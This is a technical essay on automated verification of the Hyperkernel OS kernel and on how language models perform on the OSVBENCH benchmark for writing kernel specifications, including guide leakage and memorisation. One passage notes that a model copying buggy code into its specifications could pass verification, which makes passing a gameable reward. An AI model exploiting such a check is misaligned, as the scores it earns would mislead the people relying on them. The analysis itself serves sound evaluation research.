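The caller also chooses which free page to use, and the kernel only checks that the page is free. A library in the user's program runs the loop. If the library has a bug, the program may get the wrong amount of memory, but it cannot access another process's pages, because the verifier has proved that each of the four calls preserves isolation.

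Creating a process works in a similar way. The kernel sets up a minimal process with three pages, and libraries copy the descriptors and load the program. The proof therefore does not cover whether a program is loaded correctly.

Memory addresses were another obstacle. In a conventional kernel, two different addresses can lead to the same physical memory, so a write through one pointer may change what another pointer reads. A verifier would have to account for the page tables at every access, even while the kernel was changing them. Hyperkernel avoids this by giving the kernel its own address space, where every address equals the physical one. To do so, it uses the processor's support for virtual machines, running the kernel as the host and each process as a guest.

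This made system calls slower. A call that does almost nothing took 490 processor cycles, compared with 125 on Linux. But a program could handle its own page faults in 615 cycles instead of 2,917, because the processor delivered them without going through the kernel.

When the kernel runs on one processor with interrupts off, devices are the only source of concurrency. They can write to memory at any time, but the hardware confines them to a separate region.

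Hyperkernel was the group's third attempt. They first abandoned a version in Rust, partly because Rust's type system was hard to formalise, and then a C version with a conventional memory layout. Several researchers worked on the project for about a year and spent most of that time on designs and verification techniques. They didn't have to write proofs because verification was automated, but much of the effort went instead into finding a kernel design that the solver could handle.

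### What the verifier achieved

Z3 needed 15 minutes to check the 50 trap handlers on eight cores, which corresponds to about 45 minutes on a single core. Of those 45 minutes, refinement took 12 and the general properties, with their "for all" formulas, took 33. Raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold made no noticeable difference to the time. The researchers also repeated the proof with versions of Z3 from each month since January 2016. None found a counterexample, and the time stayed mostly stable.

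To see which real bugs the method prevents, Hyperkernel's developers reviewed the ten bugs fixed in xv6 between January 2016 and July 2017. Two involved locks, which Hyperkernel does not have. Five of the other eight could not occur in Hyperkernel, including the bounds-checking bug. The last three were in the code that loads programs, which Hyperkernel moves out of the kernel, so the same mistakes could still happen there but would harm only the process concerned. This is good evidence about ordinary programming mistakes, although eight bugs from a teaching system are a small sample.

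Hyperkernel's verifier does not prove that the kernel's linked list of free pages contains every free page, or that the scheduler eventually runs every process. The list is only a suggestion to programs, and the kernel checks any page that a program picks from it.

The verifier was also fragile. Sigurbjarnarson (2020), one of its developers, recalls in *Push-Button Verification of Systems Software* that fairly simple changes to the code or to LLVM's optimisations could break verification by producing memory accesses the tool did not support. The proof was automatic for a given version of the kernel, but someone still had to maintain the verifier.

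### Heiser's objection

On the seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser (2018), one of the researchers behind seL4, called Hyperkernel's fully automatic verification an impressive achievement and noted that it came eight years after seL4's manual proof. But he considered Hyperkernel a toy system, unlike seL4, which its designers intended for real use from the start. He thought the approach does not scale beyond toys because it requires finite interfaces, and that it would not work even for a kernel as simple as seL4.

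Heiser knew the paper well because he had been its shepherd, the reviewer who guides an accepted paper through its final revision. He also had a stake in the comparison, but the technical point does not depend on that.

The `revoke` operation illustrates the difficulty with seL4. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that permit them to use particular objects, and can derive further capabilities from these. Revoking a capability means deleting everything derived from it, which may be a tree of any size. The kernel therefore needs a loop with no small upper bound, which symbolic execution cannot unroll. Moving the loop into user programs would change seL4's interface, so the proof would not apply to the existing kernel.

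Nelson and colleagues largely agree. They say their method cannot handle `revoke` or the usual versions of `fork`, `exec` and `mmap`, and that "naïvely applying" it to an existing kernel is unlikely to scale. Nelson likewise writes in his dissertation, *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, that automation requires giving up some generality.

It is harder to judge whether Hyperkernel was a toy. It was a research prototype that nobody would have used in place of Linux. It had no threads, shared pages or support for multiple processors, all of which a practical system would probably need. But it ran a file system, a network stack and a web server that hosted the paper's own files, and it could run some unmodified Linux programs, including `gzip` and Z3 itself.

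### Serval and Nickel

Serval, a later framework for building verifiers, is relevant to the stronger claim that the approach does not scale beyond toy systems. To build a verifier with Serval, a programmer writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions, and the framework runs it on symbols instead of specific numbers. The verifier for RISC-V, an open processor design, has only 1,036 lines. It checks the compiled machine code, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

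Nelson and colleagues used Serval on CertiKOS and Komodo, two systems that other groups had designed and verified by more laborious methods. Both are security monitors, small programs that run with the highest privileges and isolate other programs from one another. They chose the single-processor version of CertiKOS, which has three calls that return a process's memory quota, create a process, and give up the processor. Both systems already had finite interfaces.

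The researchers moved program loading out of CertiKOS, as they had done in Hyperkernel, because CertiKOS's specification ignored the memory that loading uses. For Komodo, they started from an unverified C prototype, which lacked some features of the verified version. CertiKOS's original isolation theorem covers sequences of actions of any length, which they could not express, so they proved properties of single actions instead. None of the refinement proofs finished until the researchers added optimisations such as splitting the program counter.

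They also applied Serval to existing software. Linux lets programs load small pieces of code, written in a language called BPF, into the kernel, where compilers translate them into machine code. Serval found 18 new bugs in two of these compilers and in Keystone, another security monitor. The developers confirmed and fixed all of them.

*Nickel*, by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, extends the method to covert channels, which let processes communicate in ways that the designers never intended. Hyperkernel's proof shows that one process cannot write to another's memory, but processes can also communicate without doing so. For example, if every process can see which pages are free, one can send a secret bit to another by taking a certain page or leaving it alone. In Nickel, the programmer states which processes may send information to which others, and the verifier uses Z3 to check both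 the specification and the code for any other flow.

Sigurbjarnarson reports these results for three systems, with times for four processor cores:

| System | What it is | Work on specification and proof | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiStar | A kernel that tracks and restricts flows of information | 6 weeks | 72 minutes |
| NiKOS | A small kernel that isolates processes | 2 weeks | 7 seconds |
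| ARINC 653 | The communication interface of an avionics standard | 1 week | 8 seconds |

One person did the specification and proof work in each case. Several researchers had spent about six months writing NiStar's code, so verification was a modest part of the total work. For ARINC 653, Nickel found all three covert channels that earlier researchers had discovered. NiStar also went beyond Hyperkernel with a verified page allocator that uses a linked list, a structure the method had seemed unable to handle.

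These results make Heiser's general claim look too strong, because the method found bugs in compilers that are part of Linux and worked on systems not designed for it. His claim about seL4 still stands. CertiKOS and Komodo suited the method because they were small and had finite interfaces, and Serval, like Hyperkernel, cannot handle unbounded loops or concurrent code. None of these projects verified an existing general-purpose kernel.

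*No Crash, No Exploit* (Nicole, Lemerre and colleagues, 2020) adds that people still have to write the invariants for "push-button" verification. It counts 438 lines of specification for the 1,845 machine instructions of the CertiKOS port. It also notes that many real-time systems have a scheduler that picks the most urgent of any number of tasks, which requires an unbounded loop.

Their own tool uses abstract interpretation, which computes for each instruction a set guaranteed to contain every value that can occur there. It handles unbounded loops and finds the invariants itself. The researchers used it to verify an unmodified industrial kernel with very few annotations. However, it proves only that the kernel cannot crash and that user programs cannot gain its privileges. Both properties apply to any kernel, so nobody has to write a specification. The tool would not detect a `close` that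 closed the wrong file of the same process.

A specification of what each call does is therefore still necessary, and researchers still use Hyperkernel to test whether models can write one. In their 2026 study, Chang and Li ran Hyperkernel's build system and Z3 on the specifications. The kernel's design makes the models' task easier in one way, because a call without loops can have a specification without loops. Doing well on these calls does not show that a model could specify the Unix version of `fork` or seL4's `revoke`.

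## How well language models write kernel specifications

Shangyu Li and colleagues released OSVBENCH in April 2025, and a revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. The best of the twelve models they tested wrote a correct specification in 55% of the tasks. In May 2026, Chang and Ziyang Li reported 97% for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after adding a guide to Hyperkernel's conventions to the prompt. The same model reached 75% without the guide, so newer models account for about half of the rise and the guide for the rest.

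Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying the benchmark's own answers, and those answers had been online for years. For both reasons, the 97% is limited evidence of how well models would do on a kernel that none of them has seen.

### The tasks

OSVBENCH has 245 tasks, five for each of the 49 Hyperkernel system calls that the kernel's verifier supports. Each task pairs a correct English description of the call with C code. The code is correct in 49 tasks. In the other 196, it contains one to five bugs that the researchers inserted at random. The bugs do not change the correct specification, so all five tasks for a call have the same answer, and the benchmark has only 49 distinct answers.

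Li and colleagues used five kinds of bug, each modelled on one that xv6's developers had fixed:

| Kind of bug | The original in xv6 |
|---|---|
| Incorrect pointer | When switching to a process, the kernel looked up the stack of the wrong process |
| Incorrect privilege | The kernel left a field at zero, which let ordinary programs operate devices directly |
| Memory leak | While freeing memory, the kernel skipped pages that were still allocated |
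| Buffer overflow | The kernel used processors' hardware numbers as positions in an array, although those numbers can have gaps and run past its end |
| Bounds checking | The kernel accepted a buffer of negative size |

The prompt supplies nearly everything except the answer. By Chang and Li's count it has about 26,000 tokens:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and assumptions | 2,000 | The task, and facts such as that the kernel runs on one processor |
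| Programming model | 10,000 | Python classes for the kernel state, with constants and functions |
| Five examples | 12,000 | Other system calls with description, code and correct specification |
| The task itself | 2,000 | Description and C code of one system call |

Li and colleagues wrote down the assumptions because many of them are implicit in Hyperkernel's verifier and would not have been available to a model. They also extracted the constants from the compiled LLVM IR, since specifications often use names that do not appear in the C code. They drafted several descriptions of each call and kept the clearest.

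OSVBENCH tests the part of specification writing that remains after experts have decided how to describe the kernel. The model writes one Python function, which averaged about 340 tokens in Chang and Li's experiments. It does not choose how to represent the kernel's state or write the invariants. Once the same classes and libraries existed, one of Hyperkernel's developers could do this step and the verification within an hour. Nelson and colleagues built those libraries while writing the first specifications, and this work took up most of their early development time.

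To grade an answer, the verifier runs both the answer and the expert-written oracle specification against many versions of the kernel, some correct and some buggy. The answer passes if the two give the same results on every version. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt.

### Scores in 2025

Li and colleagues sort the failures into two groups. A syntax error means that the specification crashed or did not run at all. A semantic error means that it ran but gave different verification results from the oracle. The table shows seven of the twelve models:

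| Model | Pass@1, all tasks | Pass@1, correct code only | Syntax errors | Semantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 55.10% | 63.27% | 23.67% | 21.22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46.53% | 51.02% | 31.02% | 24.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.90% | 46.94% | 22.45% | 32.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.82% | 42.86% | 32.65% | 26.53% |
| GPT-4o | 38.78% | 42.86% | 35.10% | 26.53% |
| o1 | 23.67% | 28.57% | 52.65% | 23.67% |
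| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.90% | 4.08% | 86.12% | 11.02% |

For a few models, the published pass and error rates add up to as much as 102%, so the error rates are approximate. All of these models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for showing which parts of the task were hard.

Much of the difficulty was in the format. When Li and colleagues gave five of the models the same prompt without any example specifications, all five scored 0%. Scores rose steeply as the prompt included one, three and then five examples. Even a specification that correctly described what `close` does would fail if its constants lacked the prefix `dt.` or its function did not return both a condition and a state.

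To the researchers' surprise, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others, and o1 scored well below GPT-4o, an older and simpler model from the same company. Format may also explain this result. Li and colleagues suspect that long chains of reasoning are hard to combine with a long prompt. But more than half of o1's answers did not run, which is weak evidence about how well it reasoned. When Chang and Li tested DeepSeek-R1 themselves, they found that its failed answers often contained reasoning in English where the prompt required a block of Python. They had also capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

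DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.53% in Chang and Li's test and 40.82% in the original test by Li and colleagues. Chang and Li attribute the gap to different versions of the service and to their having run each task once, while Li and colleagues averaged three runs. Since a model of the same name scored 14 points apart on the same tasks, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

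### Code with planted bugs

Doubao-1.5-pro passed 63% of the tasks with correct code, and its overall score implies that it passed 53% of those with buggy code. Most other models also did worse with buggy code. Li and colleagues compared each model's score for each kind of bug with its score on correct code, and the score with bugs was lower in 53 of 60 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions come from three models that scored below 25% overall, where a few lucky passes can reverse the order.

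DeepSeek-R1's row in these results probably contains a copying error. On four of the five kinds of bug, its published scores match o1's to two decimal places and are much lower than expected from its overall score. This undermines the paper's remark that memory leaks affect DeepSeek-R1 more than other bugs do, but the general pattern does not depend on this row.

Scores also tended to be lower when the code had more bugs. Li and colleagues think that faulty code makes the description harder to understand. A simpler explanation is that the model may copy the bug. In one of their examples, the description of `sys_map_proc` says that the call must reject any request for write access. The researchers had planted a bug in the corresponding check, and the model's specification got the condition wrong. The scores alone do not show how often each explanation applies.

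Still, a model that only transcribed the code would fail almost every task with a bug that changes what the call does, so Doubao's 53% means it often followed the description where it disagreed with the code. Planted bugs explain only a minority of Doubao's failures, because it failed 37% of the tasks in which the code was correct.

### An error that hides another

Li and colleagues illustrate syntax errors with the model that copied a C expression for the owner of a page of device memory. The call in question, `sys_map_pcipage`, gives a process access to such a page and must first check that the page belongs to it:

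```c
pci_table[pcipages[pcipn].devid] == pid
```

One model turned this into the first line below. With the classes in the prompt, the check should look like the second:

```python
# the model's version
old.pcipages[pcipn].devid == old.current

# a correct version
old.pci[old.pcipages[pcipn].owner].owner == old.current
```

The model's version fails because the abstract page has no `devid`. Li and colleagues suggest that, because the prompt was long, the model failed to apply the programming model and relied on the C code it was given instead.

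The model's line would still be wrong with the correct field name. The C code looks up the device to find the process that owns it, but the model's line skips this lookup and compares a device number with a process number. Python stopped at the missing field, before reaching this second mistake. Some specifications counted as syntax errors were therefore also wrong in substance, and would have failed even if the model had known the format better.

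### Repair with the verifier's messages

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat could correct their own failed specifications when given the verifier's error messages.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired in the first round | 14.67% | 11.45% |
| Remaining failures repaired in the second round | 1.56% | 2.59% |
| Pass@1 before repair | 38.78% | 46.53% |
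| Share of tasks solved after both rounds (calculated) | 48.6% | 53.9% |

The first round added nine percentage points for GPT-4o and six for DeepSeek-Chat, and the second added about one for each. Scores also rose for all three models Li and colleagues tried when they counted a task as solved if any of three or five attempts was correct.

Chang and Li expect feedback to work best on syntax errors. Python's error message may show that an expression has 32 bits where the verifier requires 64, which points directly to the mistake. For a semantic error, the verifier returns a counterexample full of raw numbers, and the model has to work out what they mean for processes and pages. The 2025 results support this only in part. GPT-4o repaired 16% of its syntax errors and 12% of its semantic errors in the first round, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired 9% and 15%.

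When code contains a bug, a correct specification disagrees with it, and feedback about the disagreement could also lead a model to change a correct condition. DeepSeek-Chat's results are consistent with this. It repaired 21% of its failures on correct code but no more than 10% for any kind of bug. For GPT-4o, the difference was small or absent for three of the five kinds of bug.

### A guide to Hyperkernel's conventions

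Chang and Li tried a different remedy, inserting a 519-line guide (about 5,000 tokens) between the examples and the task in the benchmark's otherwise unchanged prompt. Its 15 sections explain how to turn Hyperkernel's C code into its Python specifications. Some cover notation, such as which functions exist and how to write a conditional update. Others cover the kernel's data, including the exact formulas for page-table entries and the reference counts that change when a page gets a new owner.

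They then ran nine models with and without the guide, giving each model one attempt at each task:

| Model | Without the guide | With the guide | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.69% | 96.73% | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.22% | 75.10% | 13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.20% | 76.33% | 26.1 |
| Devstral 2 | 48.16% | 80.00% | 31.8 |
| Nova Premier | 43.67% | 58.78% | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.78% | 56.73% | 18.0 |
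| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.78% | 55.10% | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 | 38.78% | 49.80% | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.53% | 40.41% | 13.9 |

The guide raised scores by an average of 18.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4 without the guide scored 16.3 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2025, so on this benchmark the guide improved scores about as much as a new generation of model did.

The guide helped most with models that could follow detailed instructions but did not know Hyperkernel. Mistral's Devstral 2 made syntax errors in 31% of the tasks without the guide and in 8% with it. Qwen3 gained much less, and even with the guide 30% of its specifications ran but were wrong. About half of Qwen3's semantic errors without the guide were in simple system calls, where the model negated a condition incorrectly or picked the wrong field, mistakes that a reference document can do little to prevent.

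Without the guide, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 62 tasks, which involved 16 system calls. Only one failure was a semantic error in a simple call. Almost all the others came from calls that depend on details specific to Hyperkernel or its hardware.

### What the guide corrected

The clearest of Chang and Li's examples is a matter of notation. Hyperkernel's specifications use parentheses to read from a map and brackets to write to it:

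```python
old.procs[pid].ofile(fd)         # read
new.procs[pid].ofile[fd] = val   # write
```

The programming model in OSVBENCH's prompt does not explain this rule, so a model has to infer it from the five examples. Confusing the two was the most common syntax error. The original scores therefore partly measured how well a model could guess an undocumented interface.

The improvement was also large for inter-process communication (IPC) calls, which send messages between processes. Opus 4.6 failed all five tasks for each of `call_proc`, `send_proc` and `reply_wait_proc` without the guide and passed all fifteen with it. In `call_proc`, the kernel must check that the receiving process is willing to accept a message from the sender. The receiver's field `ipc_from` holds the number of the process it is waiting for, or 0 if it will accept a message from anyone. In the conditions Chang and Li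 print, the model required `ipc_from` to be either 0 or the sender's number without the guide, and required it to be the sender's number if it is not 0 with the guide.

They explain that the first version allows invalid states and that the second has the correct meaning. In fact the two conditions are logically equivalent:

| Value of `ipc_from` | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True |
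| The sender's number | True | True |
| Any other number | False | False |

Z3 would treat them alike, so this line cannot be why the earlier specification failed. The guide presumably corrected something else in the same function. Chang and Li list the guide's section on these calls among those on incomplete specifications, so the model may have left out one of the updates that sending a message requires.

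Their third example comes from `sys_alloc_iommu_pt`, which adds a page to the IOMMU's page tables. The new entry must contain the address of that page. Without the guide, Opus 4.6 used the formula for the processor's own page tables, which divides the start address of memory by the page size, adds the page's number, and shifts the result left. The correct specification adds the page's number times the page size directly to the start address:

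| | Address part of the entry |
|---|---|
| Without the guide | (start ÷ page size + page number), shifted left |
| With the guide | start + page number × page size |

According to Chang and Li, the model fell back on the more common x86 pattern. But if the shift is by 12 bits, the two formulas give the same address whenever memory starts at a multiple of 4,096, because pages have 4,096 bytes and the shift multiplies by 4,096. They differ only if the solver may choose some other start address. The model's mistake would then concern the verifier's assumptions about the start address, and the entry would still be right in the running kernel. The specification also has to update five bookkeeping fields for each page-table mapping, which the guide covers in a separate section, and omitting any of them would also make the proof fail.

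These examples show that the guide helped, but not exactly which of its facts helped. Chang and Li did not report results with individual sections removed, which would have tested this directly.

### The eight remaining failures

With the guide, Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks for 45 of the 49 system calls. The other four account for its eight failures:

| System call | Failures out of five | Error |
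|---|---|---|
| `sys_reclaim_intremap` | 5 | Semantic |
| `sys_alloc_intremap` | 1 | Semantic |
| `sys_alloc_io_bitmap` | 1 | Semantic |
| `sys_lseek` | 1 | Syntax |

The first two calls manage the interrupt remapping table, which controls where a device's interrupts go. To free an entry, `sys_reclaim_intremap` has to keep the state of the IOMMU, the interrupt numbers in use and the ownership of the device consistent with one another. Opus 4.6 never specified it correctly, with or without the guide. Experts found this part of the kernel hard too. One of the three mistakes that the invariants exposed in Nelson and colleagues' specification was in the call that invalidates entries in this table.

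The failure in `sys_lseek`, which moves the current position in a file, is trivial by comparison. The model called `z3.SLT` for a signed comparison, by analogy with the unsigned `z3.ULT`, but the installed version of Z3 has no such function. The model had passed all five tasks for this call without the guide. A second attempt would probably have fixed the mistake, because the error message includes the name of the missing function.

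The five tasks for each call share one answer, so Opus 4.6 often passed or failed all five together, and a single call can change the total by two points. In this respect, the benchmark's 245 tasks are more like 49 separate questions.

### How much of the answer is in the guide

To write the guide, Chang and Li ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the benchmark and sorted its 122 failures by type. For each type, they searched the oracle specifications for recurring patterns that would have prevented the error and turned these into rules. They say this required analysing 49 oracle specifications, one for every system call in the benchmark.

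They acknowledge the risk that knowledge of the answers leaked into the prompt. They reply that the guide contains only general rules and illustrations, with no complete specification for any call, and so works as a "domain textbook rather than an answer key". They also note that Devstral 2 gained the most, and that they had not used any of its developer's models to write the guide.

The second argument shows only that the guide is not tuned to Haiku 4.5's weaknesses. It does not rule out hints about specific system calls, which would help every model because all nine were tested on the same 49 calls.

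The first argument holds better for some sections of the guide than for others. The rule about parentheses and brackets applies throughout the kernel and reveals nothing about any particular call. The section on messages between processes is harder to defend. It covers four kinds of operation, and three matching system calls went from no passes to fifteen out of fifteen. With so few calls of this type, a "pattern" that covers them may be little more than their specifications in general terms. The guide is 519 lines long, compared with 804 for Hyperkernel's entire state-machine specification, which gives a rough idea of how much the guide could contain.

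A fair test of the guide would hold out some system calls. For example, Chang and Li could have written the guide from 30 of the calls and measured the gain on the other 19, but they report no such test. The 75% that Opus 4.6 scored without the guide probably understates what it could do on an unfamiliar call with good documentation, because the prompt left out basic rules of notation. Without a held-out test, the 97% it scored with the guide probably overstates it.

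The guide is still just as useful to someone who wants to add another call to Hyperkernel. They can legitimately use the 49 existing specifications, and a model given the conventions of those specifications should do better. A new kernel has no finished specifications, so someone would have to work out the conventions first. Chang and Li say that their work does not carry over to another domain without a similar analysis.

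### Could the models have memorised the specifications?

The answers could also have been in a model's training data. Nelson and colleagues published Hyperkernel and its specifications online years before the models in these experiments were trained. Li and colleagues later published OSVBENCH, and the April 2025 paper includes the full specification of `sys_close`.

No published study appears to have tested whether models recall these specifications from their training data. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper mentions removing overlapping samples from a "synthetic dataset", but the benchmark it describes has no such dataset, and the conference version omits the sentence. Chang and Li discuss leakage through their guide but not through training. The only other evidence is indirect and comes from the scores.

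The scores make it unlikely that the models were mostly reciting memorized specifications. If the 2025 models had memorized them, at least some of the models should have produced a few without examples, but all five scored zero. Opus 4.6 failed every task on the three message-passing calls, although their specifications are as public as the rest. Its answers also depended on the code in the prompt. Without the guide, it passed 80% of the tasks with correct code and 73% of those with buggy code, whereas a recalled answer would be the same for both.

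Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might remember the general style of the specifications, or the specifications of the simpler calls, and the names in the guide might help it recall the others. With the guide, Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the tasks with correct code and 96% of those with bugs, so the bugs no longer made much difference. The model could have achieved this by understanding the descriptions or by recognising the answers.

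Researchers often test for memorisation by renaming every variable and function and checking whether the score falls. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *ALIAS*, using TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems. They replaced the names in 111 tasks with random letters, so that `TypeOK`, for example, became `Octvcq`. The share of correct specifications fell from 28% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5.

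Most of that fall came from missing names, not memory. The grading program looked for certain properties by name, and in 78 of the tasks the description omitted at least one required name. A model can guess `TypeOK`, because many TLA+ authors use it, but not `Octvcq`. When the researchers ignored the names and compared what the specifications did, the fall shrank to about three points for Opus 4.8 and disappeared for GPT-5.

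Strange names can make a task harder, so even a fall in the behavioural score would not prove recall. To measure this effect, Bisharat and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different halves of the tasks and tested both copies on all of them. On tasks that a copy had not seen in this training, renaming still lowered scores by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 points for a Gemma model.

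OSVBENCH would suit a renaming test better than those TLA+ tasks did, because its prompt lists the names a specification needs and its verifier grades what the specification does. The researchers would have to rename the fields and constants consistently in the C code, the Python classes, the examples and the verifier. Meaningful new names would be better than random letters because they would make the task no harder to read.

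New system calls would be an even stronger test, because no model could have memorised their specifications and no guide could have been based on them. At the rate of an hour per call that Nelson and colleagues report, an expert would need only about a week to specify and verify twenty new calls, plus the time to write the C code.

### When recall does harm

Memorisation can also lower a score, if a model describes a well-known system from its training instead of the one it was given. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, asked models to describe the code of real systems in TLA+ and then checked the descriptions against records of what the systems did. They observed that models sometimes imitated classic TLA+ examples from their training and missed what was specific to the code they were given. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) gives the benchmark's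 published averages for leading models as nearly 100% for syntax, but about 46% for agreement with the real system and 41% for the expected invariants.

Models could easily make the same mistake with Hyperkernel, because many of its calls resemble Unix calls but behave differently. For example, a model that relied on its memory of Unix might specify a `dup` that searches for a free descriptor. The C code and the description in the prompt should prevent this, but neither OSVBENCH paper reports how often it happened.

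Cheng and colleagues allow models to have seen a system's code in training, since a human engineer would also study the code before writing a specification. Their test depends on models not having seen a finished specification, and for most of their systems none existed. Hyperkernel is a weaker test by this standard because its specifications are public, as is its code.

They also point out that OSVBENCH leaves out concurrency and assumes that a correct specification already exists. That assumption makes automatic grading possible, but it will not hold for anyone who needs a model to write a specification in the first place. Li and colleagues add that a benchmark based on one kernel may reward models for fitting that kernel, and that the scores do not measure whether a person can read the resulting specifications.

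### Newer models

The latest OSVBENCH scores appear to date from May 2026, and none is for a model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Given how much results changed between the two studies, the scores without the guide are probably lower than current models would achieve. With the guide, only eight failures remain, too few for the benchmark to distinguish well between strong models.

Researchers have also begun using models to write specifications for which no oracle exists. In the autumn 2026 proof of the xv6 kernel, AI agents helped write both the specifications that link the kernel's layers and the proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* gives no success rate for this work, but it reports that the two researchers laid out the overall plan in detail, took a large part in designing the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions totalling about three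 times the length of the paper.

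## When an accepted specification is still wrong

A verifier accepts a specification when the code refines it. This happens when both are right, but also when both contain the same mistake or when the specification requires so little that faulty code satisfies it.

### Four properties of a specification

A specification can succeed or fail in four separate respects:

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
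|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | It follows the rules of its language | Run or compile it |
| Consistent with the code | Everything it requires is true of the code | Run the verifier |
| Complete | It rules out wrong behaviour | Try it on faulty code or wrong results |
| Faithful to intent | It requires what people wanted, no more and no less | Compare it with descriptions, examples and people's judgement |

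Not all researchers use "complete" in this sense. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) calls a specification complete if it includes every property that holds of the given program, so a complete specification of a program with a bug has to include the buggy behaviour. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description in English and calls a specification complete if it rejects behaviour that the description rules out. The second definition suits kernel verification better, because the kernel's code may be wrong.

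Completeness is not enough for faithfulness. A specification that rejects everything is complete, but no useful program could satisfy it.

### A missing permission check

The system call `sys_map_proc` gives a process access to certain memory, and its English description in OSVBENCH requires it to reject any request that includes write access. Hyperkernel lets programs read some of the kernel's own records, such as its data about pages, and this call appears to do the same for the records of processes. The check matters because a program that could write to those records could tamper with other processes.

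According to the description, the call may succeed only if the write bit in the requested permissions is 0. Li and colleagues print the correct condition as `perm & dt.PTE_W != 0`, which is true when the write bit is 1. Used as the condition for success, this would accept exactly the requests that the description forbids. Either an unprinted part of the specification negates it, or the listing contains a mistake.

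Suppose that the bug in the C code removes the check. The code and the specification can then each be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| Code | Specification | Result of the refinement check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects write access | Rejects write access | The proof succeeds |
| Allows write access | Rejects write access | Counterexample: a request with the write bit set |
| Rejects write access | Allows write access | Counterexample: a request with the write bit set |
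| Allows write access | Allows write access | The proof succeeds |

The last proof succeeds only because the code and the specification contain the same mistake. Two different mistakes would still produce a counterexample. For example, the code might allow write access while the specification rejects every request.

A model that copied the behavior of every system call in OSVBENCH into its specifications, bugs included, could pass the refinement check on nearly all the tasks. It would fail only on tasks with bugs such as buffer overflows, which the verifier reports regardless of the specification. Passing verification would therefore be a poor measure for scoring models on a benchmark of this kind or rewarding them in training.

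### Whether the invariants would catch it

Hyperkernel's verifier also checks the state machine against the declarative specification, which OSVBENCH keeps fixed. Two of the properties that Nelson and colleagues proved are relevant here. The first requires every writable entry in a process's page tables to refer to a page that the process exclusively owns. The second requires that if an address leads to a writable page through all four levels of page tables, that page must be an ordinary data page that the process exclusively owns.

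The kernel's records of processes do not fit either description. If the specification of `sys_map_proc` allowed write access, the call could turn a state that satisfies these properties into one that breaks them, and the verifier would report the specification as wrong even though the code matched it. Nelson and colleagues do not discuss this call, so this is an inference from the properties they state. It assumes that the abstract state records the new mapping as an ordinary page-table entry.

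The invariants would not catch a similar omission in `sys_close`. That call must check that the process closing a descriptor owns it, or that the owner is a zombie. Suppose both the code and the specification lack this check, and process 9 closes descriptor 3 of process 7, which is still running. The descriptor's entry becomes 0 and the counts fall by one, so every reference count is still correct. The kernel would be in the same state if process 7 had closed its own file and the kernel had then switched to process 9.

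An invariant is a condition on a single state, so it cannot rule out a mistake that leaves the kernel in a state it could also reach legitimately. Ruling out the mistake requires a property of transitions, for example that a call by one process never changes the descriptors of another running process. Nickel's information-flow rules are properties of this kind.

The invariants therefore catch a shared mistake if it produces a state that a correct kernel could never reach. They miss a mistake that only lets the wrong process request an otherwise permissible action, which many permission checks exist to prevent.

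### Specifications that are too weak

A specification can also pass because it leaves something out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, use the example of a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others where they are. Their specification has three clauses, and all three are necessary. For the input [5, 1, 2, 3, 9], the right output is [3, 1, 2, 5, 9]. Removing any one clause lets a wrong output through:

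| Clause removed | A wrong output that then passes |
|---|---|
| The output has the same elements as the input | [0, 1, 2, 0, 9] |
| Elements at the other positions stay in place | [1, 2, 3, 5, 9] |
| Elements at positions 0, 3, 6, … are in order | [5, 1, 2, 3, 9] |

Without the last clause, a function that does nothing at all satisfies the specification.

A weak specification of the `close` system call might require only that the descriptor refers to no file after a successful call. Code that closed every file on the machine would satisfy it. So would code that always returned an error, because no call would ever succeed.

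An incomplete specification is less likely to be accepted in Hyperkernel's form. The Python function starts from a copy of the old state, so any field it does not mention must stay the same. If the function omits the step that lowers the reference count, it requires the count not to change, and correct code fails verification. Errors can still go unnoticed in anything the abstract state leaves out, such as the choice of error code.

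A specification may also be weak because its assumptions can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, repeat an example in which researchers gave a model a false step of arithmetic to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Likewise, if no state could satisfy a kernel specification's precondition, any code would pass.

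### What OSVBENCH counts as correct

OSVBENCH compares verification results instead of formulas. Let *K* be its set of kernel versions, *o* the oracle specification, and *V*(*s*, *k*) the verifier's result for specification *s* on kernel version *k*. An answer *s* counts as correct if

*V*(*s*, *k*) = *V*(*o*, *k*) for every *k* in *K*

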